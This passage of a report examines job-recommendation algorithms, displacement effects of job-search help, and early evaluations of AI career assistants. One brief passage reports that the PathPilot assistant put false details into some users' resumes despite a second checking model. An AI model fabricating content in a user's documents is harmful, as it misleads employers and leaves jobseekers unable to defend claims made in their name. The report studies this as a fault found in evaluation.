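| D | 10 | 90% | 10.6 | −0.6 | 36% | 0.41 |

Ranking by utility puts A first, but showing it would be almost useless. The jobseeker would need 20 applications on average to get a job like it, so they would nearly always skip it.

Ranking by the chance of applying puts B first, although C is worth more than twice as much. The jobseeker is about equally willing to apply for either, because both are slightly better than the minimum, but an application for C succeeds two and a half times as often. Applying shows that someone considers a job worth trying for, but not how much they can expect to gain.

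Ranking by the chance of success puts D first, a job that the person would usually pass up. Multiplying the two chances gives the probability that showing the vacancy leads to a hire, and ranking by that still puts D first, with 32.8 percent compared with 32.3 percent for C. C is the better choice because someone who gets it gains more, an average of 1.6 compared with 1.2 for D.

### What people want and what they can get

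France Travail's existing software compares each vacancy with what the jobseeker asked for when they registered. For the experiments, the researchers built a simplified copy that scores the match from 0 to 1 using ten criteria. Occupation and skills each get a third of the weight. Location gets a tenth, and the lowest wage the person would accept gets about 7 percent. The researchers treat this score as a measure of utility.

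To estimate the chance of success, they trained a neural network on about 67,000 past hires. It learned to score the job each person got above jobs they did not get.

The two methods disagreed widely. Bied and colleagues compared them for jobseekers in transport and logistics, who had about 19,000 vacancies to choose from. For the typical jobseeker, the network's top-ranked vacancy ranked 381st on search criteria, and the top-ranked vacancy on search criteria ranked 3,093rd on the network's score. The estimated chance of success was about 6 percent for the network's top vacancy and 2 percent for the top vacancy on search criteria.

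### The 2022 experiment

In March 2022, the researchers emailed 102,314 jobseekers in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region, and 18,947 opened the link and enrolled. Each saw ten vacancies, rated the first two and could click on any of them to read more or apply. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five rankings. One used only search criteria and another used only the network. For the other three, the researchers took a shortlist, kept the top quarter, half or three-quarters according to the network, and sorted those by search criteria.

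Search criteria alone did worst, with an average rating of 4.2 out of 10 and clicks on 4.2 percent of the vacancies shown. The ranking that kept the top half did best, with a rating of 4.4 and clicks on 4.9 percent. Its lead over the network alone could be due to chance, so the experiment is better evidence against relying on search criteria alone than for mixing the two. Under every ranking, people applied to only around half a percent of the vacancies shown, and only three people got a job they had seen on their list.

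### The 2023 experiment

Bied and colleagues then built a ranking based on predicted applications, and a combined algorithm that predicts hires but also uses search criteria and predicted applications. In June 2023 they tested both on a new group of 30,973 jobseekers, out of 150,000 invited. They also tested the two original rankings, a mix of the combined algorithm and search criteria, and a version of the hiring prediction that used XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, instead of the neural network.

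The last column of the table gives the value of each list according to the model, as a share of the value of the best possible list.

| Ranked by | Clicks per 1,000 vacancies | Applications per 1,000 vacancies | Share of best possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search criteria | 22 | 3.1 | 24% |
| Predicted hires (XGBoost) | 32 | 5.3 | 61% |
| Predicted hires (original network) | 30 | 4.0 | 63% |
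| Combined algorithm mixed with search criteria | 34 | 5.3 | 73% |
| Predicted applications | 35 | 6.9 | 83% |
| Combined algorithm | 34 | 6.0 | 91% |

The two new rankings drew about twice as many applications as search criteria alone. The better objective may not be the only reason. The combined algorithm also has a more powerful second stage, which re-ranks the original network's top 1,000 vacancies (Bied et al., 2025, *Designing Job Recommendation Algorithms for Job Seekers*). Bied et al. registered the experiment almost two years after collecting the data, so the registration isn't evidence that they chose their outcomes in advance.

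Bied and colleagues used a copy of France Travail's software in the comparison because the real version rules out so many vacancies that about half of jobseekers got fewer than ten.

### How the researchers scored each ranking

Nobody can observe the value of a vacancy directly, so Bied and colleagues estimated it from the 2023 data. They used the 1,752 applications to estimate how the chance of success depends on the scores the algorithms give a vacancy, and all 309,730 vacancies shown to estimate how the chance of applying depends on those scores. They put these two chances into the model's formula to calculate the value of every vacancy open at the time, then picked the best ten for each jobseeker. To avoid overstating the results, they made the estimates on a random half of the participants, scored the rankings on the other half, and repeated this 500 times.

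A ranking trained only to predict applications achieved 83 percent of the best possible welfare (how well off the jobseeker is), and the combined algorithm did only slightly better. One reason is that people tended to apply where they had a chance of success. The vacancies ranked by predicted applications had an estimated success rate of 1.4 percent per application, compared with 0.4 percent for those ranked by search criteria.

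Ranking by the chance that showing a vacancy leads to a hire would have come even closer to the best list, because so few people applied. If $a$ is the chance of applying and $\sigma = 1$, the value formula becomes:

$$\text{value} = p \times a \times \frac{-\log(1-a)}{a}$$

The last term is the average gain from getting the job. In the invented example, it ranges from 1.0 for A to nearly 1.7 for B, so it matters a good deal. When people apply to fewer than one vacancy in a hundred, it stays between 1 and about 1.005, so it barely affects the order. Bied and colleagues warn that predicting applications could do much worse where recommendations have more influence on applications. A chatbot that recommends a single job and drafts the cover letter might have that kind of influence.

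The order of the top rankings is less certain than the percentages suggest, because the estimated chances of success depend on few hires. The published hiring rates imply only about 32 in the whole experiment. About 13 came from the mix and 4 from the combined algorithm, although the researchers showed each to about the same number of people. This difference could be chance, but it doesn't support the model's estimate that the combined algorithm was better.

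The best possible list is also built from the same scores as the lists under test, and only the combined algorithm's score significantly predicted success. It is therefore unsurprising that this algorithm came close to the best possible list. A better predictor of success might reveal much better lists.

Ranking by search criteria did badly on every measure, including clicks and applications, which don't depend on the model. The best list would lead to a hire for only about one in 7,500 vacancies shown. At that rate, someone who saw ten new vacancies a week for six months would have about a 3.5 percent chance of getting one of the jobs, compared with 0.8 percent if the list were ranked by search criteria. Some of those people would have found other jobs anyway.

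### The inversion problem

Bied and colleagues describe the difference between B and C as a case of the inversion problem. Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, use the term for cases in which developers want to know something about a person's mind, such as what the person would prefer on reflection, but have data only on behavior. They compare this to sonar, where a submarine crew can work out what is nearby from echoes only because physicists know how sound travels through water. Similarly, inferring preferences from behavior requires a theory of how preferences produce behavior, and more behavioral data can't replace that theory.

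One of their examples is a smart pantry that reorders whatever its owner eats. The owner likes Doritos and keeps only small bags in the house to avoid overeating. The pantry detects that the Doritos always disappear and orders bigger bags. It predicts perfectly what the owner will eat but leaves them worse off. Another example is software trained on radiologists' diagnoses. It learns what radiologists say about an X-ray, including the mistakes they make when tired, but its developers wanted the radiologists' considered judgment.

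The problem in these examples arises because people act on impulse or make errors. It arises in the French model even though everyone chooses perfectly, because applying shows only that a job is worth the effort of applying. Real jobseekers face both problems. Someone may apply to meet a weekly quota, or keep applying in their old occupation out of habit, and the French method would treat those applications as evidence that the jobs were good for them.

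Kleinberg et al. argue that giving an algorithm several objectives doesn't solve the problem. If neither clicks nor applications measure what matters, balancing the two won't help. Kleinberg et al. suggest comparing quick actions with more deliberate ones, since a large gap between them is a sign that people are acting on impulse. In the 2023 experiment, the four rankings with the most clicks differed little in clicks but more in applications, which take more thought.

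They also suggest asking a small sample of people what they want on reflection, and using the answers to interpret everyone else's behavior. An assistant that talks with its users could do this with little effort. A few days after Ruth applied for a job, it could ask her whether she would still take it, and why.

Even an imperfect correction can help. People click on the top search results partly because they are at the top, and search engines improved their rankings by correcting for this. A job recommender should do the same, or it will overestimate the popularity of the jobs it lists first.

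### Do jobseekers know their chances?

The model assumes that people know $p$ when they decide whether to apply. To test whether they at least respond to it, Bied and colleagues pooled the 49,920 participants and used the random assignment of rankings to separate the effects of the two scores. People were more likely to apply to vacancies that fitted their search criteria and to those with a higher estimated chance of success. The estimates imply that a vacancy with a 2 percent chance of success must score at least half a point higher on the 0-to-1 search criteria scale to be as attractive as one with a 6 percent chance.

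This doesn't prove that people know their chances. The network learned from hires, which happen only when someone applies, so its score probably also reflects which jobs similar people like. Many jobseekers badly misjudge their general prospects, as the French and Danish advice trials found.

In the 2022 experiment, half the participants saw stars on their first two vacancies showing how well each fitted their criteria and how likely they were to get it. The stars lowered participants' average rating of the vacancies by about 0.3 points out of 10 when the list was ranked by search criteria, by about 0.2 points when it used the network's ranking, and by less for the mixes. The stars should have made no difference if people had already known how well each vacancy did on both counts. The lists that were weak on one count seem to have lost most when people learned about it.

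Wrong beliefs can make a recommendation harmful. In the model, showing someone a vacancy can't hurt them, because they apply only when it is worthwhile. But if the jobseeker in the example thought vacancy A offered a 50 percent chance instead of 5 percent, they would apply 95 percent of the time, and showing them A would leave them worse off by 0.28 on average, more than half of what they would gain from seeing C. An assistant that recommends an attractive vacancy should therefore say when the chance of getting it is low.

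Participants in the 2022 experiment also rated their own chances of getting the first two jobs (Bied et al., 2022, *Designing job recommendation algorithms for job seekers*). Comparing these ratings with whether they were hired would be a more direct test, but the experiment had far too few hires for it. In a registered trial, *Job search online*, Belot et al. (2025) plan to tell about 1,700 jobseekers in New York State how much competition there is for jobs, and to test how this information works alongside a recommender.

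### Is a good job what people say they want?

France Travail chose how much weight to give each of the search criteria that jobseekers filled in. When the researchers estimated weights from the applications of transport and logistics workers, location mattered about as much as occupation, although France Travail gives it less than a third of the weight. A closer match on experience made people less likely to apply, perhaps because some wanted to leave the kind of work they had always done.

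The criteria also leave out things that matter to people, such as the daily schedule. This may partly explain why vacancies chosen to fit people's stated criteria got the lowest ratings in both experiments. It is also a reason for an assistant to ask what someone would give up for a shorter commute or better hours, which a registration form can't do.

The final scoring avoids some of this by estimating the surplus mainly from predicted applications, but it then depends on people applying only for jobs that are good for them.

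### What happens after the hire

Contract type and length get only 0.3 percent of the weight in the search criteria score, and the model assumes that all jobs end at the same rate. This can leave out a lot, as in Detroit, where temporary-help placements did nothing for later earnings. If vacancy C were a short-term job that usually lasted half as long as the others, it would be worth less than half as much, and D would be the better recommendation. A developer could correct for this by estimating how long people tend to stay in each kind of job.

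The model also predicts each jobseeker's chances as if nobody else were applying. If an algorithm sends hundreds of people to the same vacancy, each has a lower chance than the model predicted.

Neither experiment can show whether recommendations help people find work. Everyone got a list, so there was no group without one to compare against, and the researchers counted only hires from the vacancies on the lists. Bied et al. also planned to measure how long people in the 2022 experiment stayed unemployed and what kind of contracts they got, but the paper doesn't report those outcomes.

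Other trials have measured employment. In *How can AI improve search and matching?*, Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023) tested a recommender that learned only from clicks on Sweden's largest job board. Over the following six months, employment was about 0.7 percent higher among the people who saw its suggestions. They applied for more jobs, but their additional applications succeeded less often than those they would have sent anyway. So ranking by clicks can help, but the trial doesn't show whether a better objective would have helped more.

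*The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search* (Behaghel, Gurgand and colleagues, 2024) describes a French trial with about 800,000 people that directed jobseekers toward firms likely to hire. Applications to these firms were 2.7 times as effective as applications to the average firm. The rate at which people found short-term jobs rose by 1 percent, which is a reason to check what kind of work people find through a recommender based on hiring chances.

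France Travail and the researchers are now testing recommendations over a longer period. *Testing Recommender System with jobseekers in France* (Nathan et al., 2025) describes weekly emails with ten vacancies, chosen either by the hiring algorithm or by the agency's existing software. The researchers divided the region into 3,060 small labor markets, some of which get no emails. In the others, either 25 or 90 percent of jobseekers get them, so the researchers can measure whether jobseekers crowd each other out of jobs. They will track earnings, time out of work and jobs that last more than six months. They also plan to ask people who find work how satisfied they are with the job, and use the answers to predict how much each vacancy would be worth to other jobseekers. The trial is due to end on December 31, 2026.

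## When one jobseeker's gain is another's loss: the French counseling experiment

If an assistant helps Ruth, the claims processor, win a job that would otherwise have gone to another applicant, she gains but the number of people in work stays the same. Economists call this crowding out, or a displacement effect, which is unrelated to the term "displaced workers." Most randomized trials of help for jobseekers, including those in Rhode Island and Nevada, can't detect it. It can even make a program look more effective, because people in the control group may be applying for the same jobs, and any losses they suffer widen the gap between the two groups. Researchers in France designed an experiment to get around this problem.

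### Private counseling for young graduates

In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2012), Crépon, Duflo and colleagues studied a program for jobseekers under 30 who had at least a two-year degree and had been out of work or underemployed for six months or more. The government paid private agencies to counsel them. A caseworker was supposed to meet each participant at least once a week, look for suitable vacancies and review their search plan.

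The agencies' full fee was between €1,600 and €2,100. They earned 25 percent of it when someone enrolled, 40 percent when that person signed a contract for more than six months, and the rest if the person was still working six months later.

Enrollment was voluntary, and 43 percent of the unemployed people offered the program enrolled. People offered the program received more help with resumes and interviews, but were no more likely to be introduced to a specific employer. Crépon and colleagues suggest that the program may have worked mainly by keeping people motivated to search.

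### Two rounds of random assignment

The experiment covered 235 local employment offices, each serving a small labor market. The researchers sorted the offices into groups of five with similar areas. Within each group, they randomly assigned one area to each of five rates, so that 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of its eligible jobseekers would be offered counseling. They then chose at random which jobseekers in each area would get an offer.

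An invented example shows why both rounds are useful. Suppose every town has 1,000 jobseekers, and in the towns with a program, 500 of them get help. The results could come out in either of these ways:

| | Help adds jobs | Help only changes who gets them |
|---|---|---|
| Found work, town without the program | 40% | 40% |
| Found work with help, program town | 44% | 42% |
| Found work without help, program town | 40% | 38% |
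| Gap within the program town | 4 points | 4 points |
| Number who found work in the program town | 420 | 400 |

A trial run only inside the program towns would show a gain of 4 percentage points in both cases. Comparison with other towns shows that in the second case, half of that apparent gain comes from lower employment among people who got no help, and no more people are in work overall.

The choice of towns has to be random too. If officials had chosen the towns with the fewest jobs, low employment among jobseekers who got no counseling could have looked like crowding out when it only reflected the local economy.

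### Gains and losses over 20 months

The main analysis covers 11,806 people who did not report having a job when the researchers drew the names. A stable job means a permanent contract or a fixed-term contract of at least six months. The effects are in percentage points.

| | After 8 months | After 12 months | After 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a stable job, people without an offer | 36.5% | 45.4% | 57.6% |
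| People with an offer, compared with others in the same areas | +2.5 | +1.0 | −1.4 |
| People without an offer, compared with areas without the program | −2.1 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| People with an offer, compared with areas without the program | +0.3 | +0.9 | −1.8 |

After eight months, an ordinary trial comparing people who were and weren't offered counseling would have shown a gain of 2.5 percentage points. But most of that gap arose because people not offered counseling did worse than similar people in areas without the program. The estimate of their loss is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from a loss of about 4.6 points to a gain of about 0.4. By 12 months, both the gain and the loss had shrunk to sizes that chance could easily explain. The program had no lasting effect on earnings.

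J-PAL's *Counseling and Job Placement for Young Graduate Job Seekers in France* reports that the early gain came from fixed-term contracts, with no increase in permanent ones. Fixed-term contracts of just over six months were the cheapest way for the agencies to earn their fee.

The average effect of an offer was close to zero partly because more than half of those offered counseling did not enroll, so they faced tougher competition without any extra help. Participants probably did gain. Crépon and colleagues estimate that for every 1,000 participants, 36 had a stable job after eight months because of the program. But for those 1,000 participants, there were about 2,300 eligible people in the same areas who did not take part, and a drop of 2.1 percentage points in the share of them with stable jobs means 48 fewer stable jobs.

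Both figures have wide margins of error, so the program may not have reduced the total number of stable jobs. But a comparison within the program areas alone would have suggested that it added 57 jobs per 1,000 participants. At an extra cost of €585 per participant, that would be about €10,000 per job, with each job found four months earlier on average. After subtracting other jobseekers' losses, the estimates give no sign that the program created any additional jobs.

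### Where the losses were largest

Crowding out was worst where jobs were scarce. In areas with above-median unemployment, people who entered the experiment between April and July 2008 were searching as the recession took hold. Those without an offer were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a stable job than similar people in areas without the program. Those with an offer were 6.6 points more likely to have one than their neighbors without an offer, but still about a point less likely than if the program had never come to their area. Everywhere else, the loss for people without an offer was 0.9 points and could have been due to chance.

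Competition among similar jobseekers also seemed to matter, though the evidence is less consistent. In occupations where eligible graduates made up a large share of young jobseekers, such as teaching and psychology, people not offered counseling were 4 percentage points less likely to have a long fixed-term contract, compared with 1.3 points across all occupations. But when permanent contracts are included, the loss in the occupations with many eligible graduates was only half a point. The losses were clear for men but not for women, which Crépon and colleagues had not expected and could not explain.

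The losses appeared to grow with the share of eligible graduates offered counseling, from 1.2 points in areas where 25 percent got an offer to 2.6 points at 50 percent and 3.9 points at 75 percent, but the experiment was too small to rule out chance. Eligible graduates were only 19 percent of young jobseekers on average, so even a large change in the share offered counseling changed overall competition very little. For the same reason, some of the losses probably fell on jobseekers outside the study, such as those without degrees, whom the researchers could not track.

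These results matter for displaced workers because a closure puts many people with similar skills on the same local job market at once. If all of Ruth's former colleagues consult the same assistant in a town with few office jobs, they will be in much the same position as the French graduates who searched for work during the recession.

### Online advice in Denmark

Denmark's employment agency added a dashboard to its website that showed jobseekers suitable vacancies and alternative occupations. A trial varied the share of people who received this automated advice. Altmann, Glenny, Mahlstedt and Sebald describe the results in IZA World of Labor's *Direct and indirect effects of online job search advice*.

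In local labor markets where fewer than half of jobseekers received the advice, it raised recipients' working hours and earnings by more than 5 percent. Where more than three-quarters received it, recipients worked and earned about as much as the control group, and significantly less than recipients in the low-share areas. Data on applications suggest that the effects came from changes in how jobseekers competed for vacancies across occupations, so a tip about an occupation with little competition loses its value when many people receive it.

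A developer could easily miss this because a pilot usually reaches a small share of jobseekers. Its results would look like those from the low-share areas, and the gain might disappear once many jobseekers used the assistant.

### Can better matching create jobs?

The opposing view is that the number of jobs can change. In standard models of job search, firms open more vacancies when it gets easier to fill them, so helping some people search better doesn't have to hurt anyone else. Crowding out appears in models where each extra worker is worth less to the firm than the last, for example because it has only so many managers or machines. Firms then hire only some of the extra applicants. When demand is weak, firms have few jobs to fill however well people search, and job-search help mostly changes who gets them.

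The French results fit this second kind of model, but they also support part of the reply, because the experiment found no clear crowding out in stronger markets. Crépon and colleagues review two earlier studies that also found little sign of it, one of a British program for unemployed young people and one that gave workers short-term jobs in an online marketplace. Other studies they review, from France and Denmark, found signs of crowding out.

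The best recent evidence is from Sweden. *Does Job Search Assistance Reduce Unemployment?* (Cheung, Egebark and colleagues, 2025) also randomized in two stages. Job search assistance reduced unemployment among people who received it but crowded out others. The gains came from caseworkers referring people to specific vacancies, which helped them apply for the most relevant jobs earlier. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the overall assessment of the program depends on where the losses fall and how much more firms hire in response.

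Better matching could also be worthwhile without adding any jobs. If a former nurse is working in an office and a former bookkeeper in a care home, swapping jobs would leave both better off and total employment unchanged. Earnings didn't rise in the French program, so it shows no sign of this, but it paid its agencies for contracts of a certain length, not for how well the jobs fit.

The evidence that help for jobseekers can crowd out other jobseekers in a weak labor market is stronger than the evidence that it creates jobs in a strong one. But the experiments followed people for at most two years, and firms may take longer than that to respond.

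### When everyone's cover letter improves

AI writing tools can also crowd people out by making it harder for employers to tell applicants apart. In April 2023, Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short remote projects, introduced a button that writes a cover letter for a particular job. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, analyzed more than 5 million letters for about 100,000 programming and marketing jobs from before and after the launch. Only members on certain paid plans could use the tool, and employers couldn't see who had used it.

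The researchers measured how closely a letter fitted the job by scoring the overlap between its keywords and those in the job description. They then compared changes among workers with and without access to the tool, allowing for the release of GPT-4 a month earlier.

Using the tool made letters fit the job much more closely. It also raised the chance of a callback, meaning that the employer started a private chat with the applicant, by 3.6 percentage points, an increase of about half over the 7 percent rate before the launch. But the estimate is only weakly significant, and the gain faded after two months. The effect on job offers was too uncertain to interpret. Part of the gain may also be other applicants' loss, because the comparison counts a callback twice if it moves from someone without the tool to someone with it.

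Meanwhile, the letters became less useful to employers. The link between a well-tailored letter and a callback weakened by 51 percent, and the link with a job offer by 79 percent. Employers relied more on workers' review scores from past work on the site, and the link between those scores and callbacks strengthened by about 5 percent. The share of jobs that led to a hire did not change noticeably.

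Cui and colleagues explain the weaker link with a model in which employers use letters to judge skill. When some applicants have the tool, an employer discounts each letter by the amount that the tool probably added:

$$\text{letter as the employer judges it} = h - A \times g(h)$$

Here $h$ is the quality of the letter, $A$ is the improvement from the tool and $g(h)$ is the chance that a letter of that quality had help. Suppose the tool adds 10 points, and two applicants send letters worth 80. One wrote hers alone, while the other's would have been worth 70 without the tool. If the employer thinks half of such letters had help, she values both at 75. The applicant who used the tool gains 5 points, and the one who didn't loses 5. If everyone used the tool, the employer would take 10 points off every letter and nobody would gain.

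Relying on work histories hurts newcomers on a freelance site, and a displaced worker changing occupation is also a newcomer. Ordinary employers may respond differently because they have no review scores to consult. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially weak ones, but did not increase interview invitations, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that matter less. When recruiters learned that applicants were using the models, they valued good self-written letters more.

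Some employers now have an AI system interview applicants before a recruiter considers them. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, tested this with applicants for junior technical jobs. When recruiters saw reports from these interviews, 46 percent of the people they shortlisted passed a final interview with a hiring manager, compared with 29 percent when recruiters had only resumes and an automated score. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the system, but the hiring managers did not know which group each candidate came from. The interview takes 30 to 40 minutes, and about three-quarters of the people invited never completed it. If AI-written applications push more employers toward such tests, some of the time jobseekers saved on letters will go to interviews.

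### What an assistant with millions of users should do

Helping everyone send more applications is the clearest case of wasted effort. Suppose 500 people compete for 100 vacancies and send 10 applications each. Every vacancy gets 50 applications, each with a 2 percent chance of success. If an assistant doubles the number of applications everyone sends, each one's chance falls to 1 percent, the same number of people get jobs, and employers have twice as much to read. Yet anyone who kept sending 10 would be less likely to get a job than the others. An assistant would do more good by helping users choose vacancies that suit them and by telling them when an application isn't worth sending.

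The assistant should also avoid sending everyone to the same vacancies, which happens when software ranks jobs for each person separately. Suppose Ruth and her former colleague Sam each have a 50 percent chance of suiting a hospital's billing office, which needs one person and will choose at random if both are suitable. Ruth also has a 45 percent chance of getting a job with an insurance broker, while Sam has only 10 percent. If the assistant considers them separately, it sends both to the hospital, where competition cuts each one's chance to 37.5 percent, and the broker's job stays empty. If it sends Ruth to the broker and Sam to the hospital, their chances rise to 45 and 50 percent.

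*ReCon* (Mashayekhi and Lijffijt, 2023) takes this approach, giving an ordinary job recommender the added goal of spreading vacancies more evenly. In tests on two job market datasets, it spread them well and still suggested suitable jobs, but such tests can't show whether more people would find work.

Spreading applicants out doesn't always suit each of them. If Ruth's chance with the broker were 30 percent, sending her there would still raise the expected number of hires from 0.75 to 0.8, but it would lower her own chance of being hired. An assistant that claims to act for Ruth shouldn't do that without telling her. It could show her that her chance at the hospital is 37.5 percent, taking other applicants into account, and let her decide. In many cases, this would spread people out by itself, because crowded vacancies would look less attractive.

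Who misses out on a job matters, as well as how many people do. If help moves an opening from someone who would have found another within two weeks to someone who has been searching for a year, it does some good even if total employment stays the same. An assistant that mostly helps the strongest candidates moves openings in the opposite direction.

To measure these effects, a developer has to offer the assistant to different shares of jobseekers in different places, leave some places out, and track employment for everyone, including people who don't use it. France Travail's trial of weekly job recommendations follows this design. A developer without such a trial can report what users gained compared with non-users, but should not describe the difference as jobs created.

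## Generative AI career assistants: what their first evaluations measured

The researchers who tested Bob Emploi used official records to see which jobseekers found work. Few evaluators have done the same for assistants built on large language models. Most have counted users, asked whether they liked the assistant, or scored its replies. These methods can find faults worth fixing, but they can't show whether people got jobs they would not have found otherwise.

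### SkillUp AI and PathPilot: use and satisfaction

SkillUp is a US nonprofit that helps people, many of them without college degrees, find training and jobs. Its chatbot, SkillUp AI, answered career questions and pointed users to courses and other resources on its website. MDRC, which had run the GAIN experiment in California, led the evaluation. After small rounds of user testing, SkillUp ran a pilot with 500 people and a beta test with 5,000. According to SkillUp's *When “Good Enough” Isn’t Good Enough*, the chatbot did well on simple questions but fell short when people needed help changing careers. SkillUp attributes this to indecision, low confidence and unclear goals, which a question-and-answer format does little to resolve. Ruth, the claims processor, could learn from such a chatbot what a surgical technologist earns, but she would still have to decide whether to leave insurance.

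According to SkillUp, MDRC had planned to follow a first phase, which looked at how people used the chatbot and how relevant its answers were, with a randomized experiment on an improved version. The experiment was to measure use, placement into training courses and course completion. A study of employment and earnings was only a later possibility, although the launch announcement, HRTech Cube's *SkillUp Coalition Announced the Launch of SkillUp AI*, said MDRC would measure the chatbot's impact on employment.

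The randomized phase probably hasn't happened. SkillUp's *Using AI to Help Job Seekers* describes MDRC's report as covering the pilot and the beta test, and neither organization appears to have published experimental results. SkillUp has since turned to AI agents that could navigate websites and complete tasks for users. Course completion would have been a weak measure of success in any case, because participants in Trade Adjustment Assistance gained far more credentials than the comparison group but still earned less four years after losing their jobs.

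Canada's PathPilot does more than SkillUp's chatbot. It suggests vacancies and courses, tailors resumes, writes cover letters and runs mock interviews. Future Skills Centre's *PathPilot Evaluation Report* (2026) covers April to December 2025. The developer, GuruLink, hoped to reach 2,000 users in that period, and 884 people submitted registration forms. Half of those who gave their age were in their twenties. Only 29 percent of those who gave their employment status were unemployed, so reemployment would have been the wrong outcome to measure for most of them.

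About 42 people answered the follow-up survey. Of these, 30 (73 percent) agreed that PathPilot was a helpful resource for exploring careers, and nobody disagreed. The evaluators suggest that none of its users would want it withdrawn, but those 30 people were about 3 percent of those who registered, and people who gave up on the tool were probably less likely to reply. The evaluation had no comparison group and no data on hiring, apart from remarks such as one user's comment that PathPilot had helped them get an interview.

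The focus groups were more useful because they found specific faults. PathPilot had put false details into some resumes, even though a second AI model checked its output before users saw it. Career advisers worried that people with weaker English would miss such errors. One adviser described a client who had an impressive new resume but couldn't talk about its contents in a mock interview. The advisers liked the interview practice best because it got people to prepare more. The evaluators concluded that if AI tools mainly produced more low-quality applications, jobseekers would just "fail more quickly and often."

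An outside company's automated test had also given PathPilot's answers 4 out of 4 for relevance. But the test questions contained placeholders instead of a user's city and country, so PathPilot asked for the location and suggested general resources. The score therefore showed that the answers were about careers, but not whether they suited a particular user.

### AI tools at Per Scholas

Per Scholas, the training provider with the largest earnings gains in the WorkAdvance trials, reports on two pilots of Coach, a career-coaching assistant made by the nonprofit CareerVillage, with more than 300 learners. It compared a version in which using Coach was more or less optional with one that built Coach into weekly career classes from the start of the course. In the structured version, 92 percent of learners used Coach and 89 percent of cybersecurity learners earned their certification.

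Both the structured and flexible versions included Coach, so comparing them can show how to get people to use it but not whether it helps them. Per Scholas says the structured version did better, but its announcement doesn't give the flexible version's rates. Certification is also an odd measure of a career coach because the exams cover technical knowledge, although learners who see a job prospect may be more likely to finish. Per Scholas leaves the effect on employment to later research.

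Getting people to use a tool matters. Nearly half of the learners offered an earlier AI tutor at Per Scholas never used it. It worked for those who did, though they may have been the most determined students.

CareerVillage also gives Coach's users a standard survey of career readiness at the start and again later. Without a comparison group, the survey can't separate Coach's effect from that of the course the learners are taking.

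The American Institutes for Research (AIR) is running a longer study at Per Scholas. AIR's *Accelerating Careers Through AI* lists three tools: a resume coach, an interview coach, and a tool that checks how well a resume matches the skills in a job ad. AIR is comparing five combinations of these tools with different amounts of staff support. According to AIR's *Helping People Land Better Jobs Using Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, it will then choose one combination for wider use and track participants' job readiness, whether they get jobs, and how long that takes.

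AIR scheduled an interim report for summer or fall 2026 but does not appear to have published it yet. The final report is due in summer 2028. The plans don't mention a group without AI tools, so the study may show which combination works best but not whether any beats Per Scholas's usual help.

### Britain's new tools for jobseekers

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has been testing new digital support since September 2025 and planned to open a combined jobs and careers service in England in October 2026, according to the government's *Jobs and careers service* roadmap. In a June 2026 speech, Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced an AI tool to help people out of work find jobs and write resumes. The Star's *Starmer to roll out UK job centre tools to beat AI* (2026) reported that the department would try an AI assistant for three months. Anthropic had agreed to help build and pilot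 an optional assistant for jobseekers, according to FutureScot's *Anthropic to build and pilot a dedicated AI assistant tool*. The department does not appear to have published results from the trial or the pilot.

The department's *How user-centred design shaped a new jobs and careers homepage* (2026) describes how it designed the homepage for the new service. Designers sorted jobseekers into four groups, from "resilient and ready" to "stuck and overwhelmed," by how confident they were of finding work and how much they were doing to find it. They then compared a design that presented the available tools with one that showed a statement for each group, such as one about sending many applications and getting nowhere, and directed users from there to suitable tools. The design with the statements did much better.

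The French researchers who sent motivational messages to pessimists also sorted people by their expectations, but they then checked who found work. The British designers checked whether users could navigate the tool and recognized themselves in the statements, but users can recognize themselves even if the tool doesn't help them.

The government's JobHelp website warns that employers quickly recognize AI-written content and use it to narrow down applications. If the new assistant's resumes read like everyone else's, users could save time but get fewer interviews, which is another reason to track more than the number of resumes produced.

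Two local projects will be hard to evaluate for other reasons. In Barnsley, a pilot planned for September 2026 will teach jobseekers to use AI for applications and interview practice, with referrals from the public employment service. *Barnsley residents to get practical AI training to help them find work* describes the pilot as for people already comfortable with technology. They might find work faster than other jobseekers even without the training. In Liverpool, government engineers will start work in January 2027 on tools for people aged 16 to 24 and their advisers, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work* (2026).

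FutureDotNow's *How to be work-ready in the age of AI* reports that teaching digital and AI skills to jobseekers in south-west England almost doubled their chances of getting a job. The program also included workshops and one-to-one coaching, so any gain can't be credited to AI skills alone. FutureDotNow doesn't identify the comparison group in its summary, so the participants may have had better prospects than that group to begin with.

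### Scoring answers before release: CareerNet

CareerNet is a set of career questions and answers that developers can use to test an assistant before anyone relies on it. It covers healthcare support jobs, computer science and retraining. The questions come from CareerVillage's online community, and career advisers rated the answers. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Can AI Give Reliable Career Advice?* describes a test in which three models answered 300 of the questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fully complete answers to about 77 percent of them. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did best on coherence.

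The summary compares these results to a grade of C. It calls one of its two measures "correctness" but defines it as whether an answer was well written and easy to follow. A fluent answer that gave the wrong license requirement for nursing assistants could therefore score well. It could also score well on the other measure, completeness, because it would have covered the topic. Newer models may score higher, but the correctness measure would still not test whether their answers are accurate.

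Renaissance Philanthropy suggests using automated scoring to stop incomplete answers from reaching users. This could help when someone asks what a job requires, but it would work less well when the best reply is a question. If a user asked how to become a surgical technologist, a complete answer would cover courses, certification and pay. It would get the same score whether or not the user had another job offer, even though that offer could decide whether the course was worth taking.

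### Scoring conversations: an interview coach for people leaving prison

The Center for Employment Opportunities, a US nonprofit, helps people find work after prison. Its AI coach, ACE, runs mock interviews by phone and gives feedback on the answers. Participants liked it, but staff could check its behavior only by reading transcripts of 8 to 20 pages. If ACE praised an answer that said too much about a conviction, the participant might repeat it in a real interview and not get the job. *What We Learned Building an AI Eval System with a Reentry Nonprofit* describes how Welch and Ghoshal (2026) built a scoring system over ten weeks.

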